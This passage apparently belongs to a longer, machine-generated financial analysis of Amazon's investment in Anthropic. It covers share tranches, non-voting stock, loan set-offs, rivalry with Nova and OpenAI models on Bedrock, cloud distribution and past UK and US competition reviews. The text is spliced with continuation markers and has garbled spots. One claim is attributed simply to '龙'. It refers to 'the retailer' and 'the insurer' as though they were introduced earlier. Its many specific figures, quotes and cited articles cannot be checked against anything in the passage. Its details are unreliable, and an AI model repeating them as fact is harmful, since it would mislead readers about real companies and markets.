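| Rest of the further $20 billion | $15 billion | Available if Anthropic meets the conditions |

Amazon had therefore invested $18 billion, and the total would reach $33 billion if Anthropic received the rest.

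In April, Amazon tied the later money to commercial milestones. According to Zinner's more specific account of the contracts, the remaining $15 billion comes in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the capacity units for these targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Some of Amazon's money will therefore probably return to Amazon as payment for computing. One $5 billion step would cover five to six months of the average minimum. Even the full $33 billion is less than a third of $110 billion, so Anthropic has to find most of the money elsewhere.

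Amazon bought its April shares cheaply. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that the price valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money, although other investors had offered to invest at a valuation of more than $800 billion. At the higher valuation, Amazon would have received less than half as many shares. Anthropic may have accepted the low price to secure computing capacity, or it may have used a price from an earlier deal, since Google had agreed to buy the same type of share in March.

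### A large stake without ordinary votes

Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares were worth $159 billion at that price, according to *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (Liverance, 2026).

Those shares make up 14.7% of Anthropic, even though the contracts limit Amazon to 12%. Amazon can waive the limit and presumably did, but the contractual percentage may also be calculated differently from the published one.

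Amazon's shares in Anthropic have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. A company set up by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Amazon therefore can't use its shares to make Anthropic favour AWS, and its influence comes from its contracts, computers and access to customers.

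*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the prospectus sections on major shareholders and related parties cover holders of voting shares, so they omit Amazon, which has no votes. An investor who read only those sections would miss one of Anthropic's most important relationships.

### Settling old loans with Claude money

Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion, of which $6.2 billion was still outstanding in the accounts for June. The loans carry no interest. They were supposed to convert into shares, but that would have taken Amazon over its 12% limit.

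When the loans fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash. Amazon can instead choose a set-off, keeping money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements until it has recovered the loans. Those agreements may include the ones for selling Claude.

If AWS owed Anthropic $400 million a month from Claude sales and Amazon used a set-off to recover $2 billion, Anthropic would receive nothing from those sales for five months. Its debt would fall by $2 billion, but it would still have to pay its staff and suppliers during those months.

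Amazon has little reason to use a set-off while Anthropic's shares are valuable. The loans convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) that they give Amazon a claim to 1.84 billion shares in total, worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price. Taking back the full $6.2 billion would be better only if the shares had lost about 96% of that value. A set-off would therefore come when Anthropic badly needed the cash from its AWS sales.

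Amazon converted only part of the loans when Anthropic went public. Technopolis News puts its stake at 23.8% if it converted the rest.

### Amazon's own models and OpenAI's

Amazon develops its own models, called Nova, and sells them on Bedrock alongside Claude. It released the first Nova models in December 2024 and a second generation a year later.

OpenAI's models arrived on AWS in stages. In August 2025, Bedrock added two models whose weights OpenAI had made public. In November that year, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS over seven years. The larger deal came in February 2026, two months before the one with Anthropic:

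- Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion up front and the rest subject to conditions.
- OpenAI added $100 billion to its AWS commitment, over eight years.
- AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that build and manage agents.
- The two companies agreed to develop a service on Bedrock that lets OpenAI's agents keep their context from one step to the next.

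By July, Bedrock customers could use GPT-5.6, and by October GPT-6 Astra.

GeekWire's *Amazon Invests Up to $25 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) called Amazon's deal with OpenAI "identical" to its deal with Anthropic. In both, Amazon invests in a developer that promises to buy its computing, but the amounts differ. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of computing contracts between Amazon and the two developers. Anthropic accounts for $110 billion of this, and the remaining $138 billion matches the $38 billion and $100 billion that OpenAI announced. Amazon also promised OpenAI more money than it promised Anthropic.

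Amazon's reward therefore depends on which model the retailer chooses, and where:

| The retailer's choice | What Amazon earns from the sale | Other benefit to Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude through AWS | A fee | A more valuable stake in Anthropic |
| Claude directly or through another cloud | Nothing | A more valuable stake in Anthropic |
| An OpenAI model on Bedrock | Its share of the price, which is not public | A more valuable stake in OpenAI |
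| Amazon Nova | The full price, less the cost of running it | None from a stake |

Amazon does not necessarily earn more by selling Nova than by selling Claude. If Amazon's fee on $100 of Claude sales is $35 and Anthropic pays for the computing, Amazon would earn more from $100 of Nova sales only if running Nova costs it less than $65. Amazon could also lose the sale by pushing a weaker model on a customer who wants Claude.

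The stake gives Amazon a further reason to help Claude. A 1% rise in Anthropic's share price from the offer price would add about $1.6 billion to the stake's value. But this gain would appear in Amazon's accounts, not in an individual sales team's results, and an AWS salesperson with a Bedrock target could probably meet it just as well by selling GPT.

### Testing Anthropic's warning

In its amended prospectus, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The draft warned that the cloud providers' knowledge of Anthropic's prices could affect capacity and promotion, and that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and hurt Anthropic's access to computing, according to 龙.

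AWS could act on what it knows without ending the partnership. If it saw that the insurer's Claude bill had doubled, for example, it could offer the insurer a discount on an OpenAI model for the same work. No public evidence shows that AWS has done this, but a private sales offer would rarely become public.

There is more evidence on capacity, and it doesn't point to favouritism. Claude customers complained of shortages on Bedrock in 2025, before AWS sold OpenAI's most advanced models, so favouring those models can't have caused the shortages. The problem may change now that AWS has promised large amounts of computing to both Anthropic and OpenAI, because if a new data centre opens late, AWS will have to decide which of them has to wait for capacity.

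*Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic manages its chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as one pool. Anthropic could therefore train a model elsewhere if AWS ran short of capacity. This would help the insurer less, because its requests to Claude on Bedrock have to run on machines that AWS controls.

The launch in India fits the warning better. OpenAI's models got in-country inference in August 2026, before Claude. A bank in Mumbai that needed a model that month would have had a reason to pick GPT. This is only one case, and AWS may have found the smaller OpenAI models easier to fit into its Indian data centres.

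Other launches suggest AWS still promotes Claude heavily. Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud, the managed agents preview and Claude in AI Factories all launched within three days, though AI Factories also offer OpenAI's models.

These launches also support Anthropic's argument that working with cloud providers helps it reach more buyers than any one company could alone. Anthropic would need years to build its own version of GovCloud, with separate data centres, approved staff and government certificates. AWS had already done that work, so a defence contractor can use Claude today.

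Cloud marketplaces brought in 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% in the same period of 2025. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, so it must have fallen to about 40% in the third quarter, the first full quarter after the Claude Platform on AWS became generally available. Anthropic's other sales therefore grew faster than its cloud marketplace sales that quarter.

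Cloud sales still came to about $6.8 billion that quarter, compared with $7.8 billion in the whole first half. Amazon and its rivals clearly bring in a lot of business. But Anthropic also found plenty of buyers without them, so its claim about reach is stronger for regulated and government customers than for a typical software company.

### Claude on the other large clouds

In April, Anthropic called Claude the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds: AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. "Frontier" has no fixed definition but usually means the most capable current models.

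Claude is still on all three clouds, as Anthropic repeats in its prospectus, but the claim that it is the only one is harder to rely on. OpenAI's models, long available on Azure, are now on AWS too. SpaceXAI's Grok came to Azure in May 2025 and was also on Bedrock by October 2026. Either rival would match Claude's coverage by adding its latest models to Google Cloud. A company that chooses Claude for its wider coverage should first check Google's current list of models.

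The advantage matters most to companies that use more than one cloud. If the retailer bought a business that ran everything on Azure, both companies could use the same Claude model and keep most of their prompts, even if their bills stayed separate.

AWS has also lost its lead in offering the full Claude Platform. The Google Cloud version launched a little over five months after the AWS version but got fast mode first. Amazon's larger stake in Anthropic evidently did not ensure that AWS customers got every feature first.

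Microsoft has sold Claude models on Azure since November 2025, when it also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. But AWS and Google Cloud are the only large clouds known to offer the full platform. An Azure customer who needs a particular tool, such as managed agents, would need to check whether Microsoft's version includes it.

### What competition authorities have concluded

In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under UK merger rules, because Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was not large enough. The authority therefore did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition. In a separate decision that November, it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

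In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on the partnerships between Amazon and Anthropic, Google and Anthropic, and Microsoft and OpenAI. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other companies to obtain computing and skilled engineers, and more expensive for AI developers to switch cloud providers. They also warned that cloud companies could gain sensitive technical and business information, a risk similar to the one Anthropic later described to investors. The staff did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

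Both reviews came before the April 2026 agreement and describe a much smaller business. Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2023 was $41 million, so it couldn't have met the UK's £70 million revenue threshold. The threshold has since risen to £100 million, but Anthropic would now meet it if Britain accounted for at least 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

In a new case, the British authority would still have to show that Amazon can influence how Anthropic runs its business. Amazon's non-voting shares make that harder to prove. But the authority can also consider commercial ties, and Anthropic now has a ten-year spending commitment to Amazon, which also sells Claude and holds Anthropic debt.
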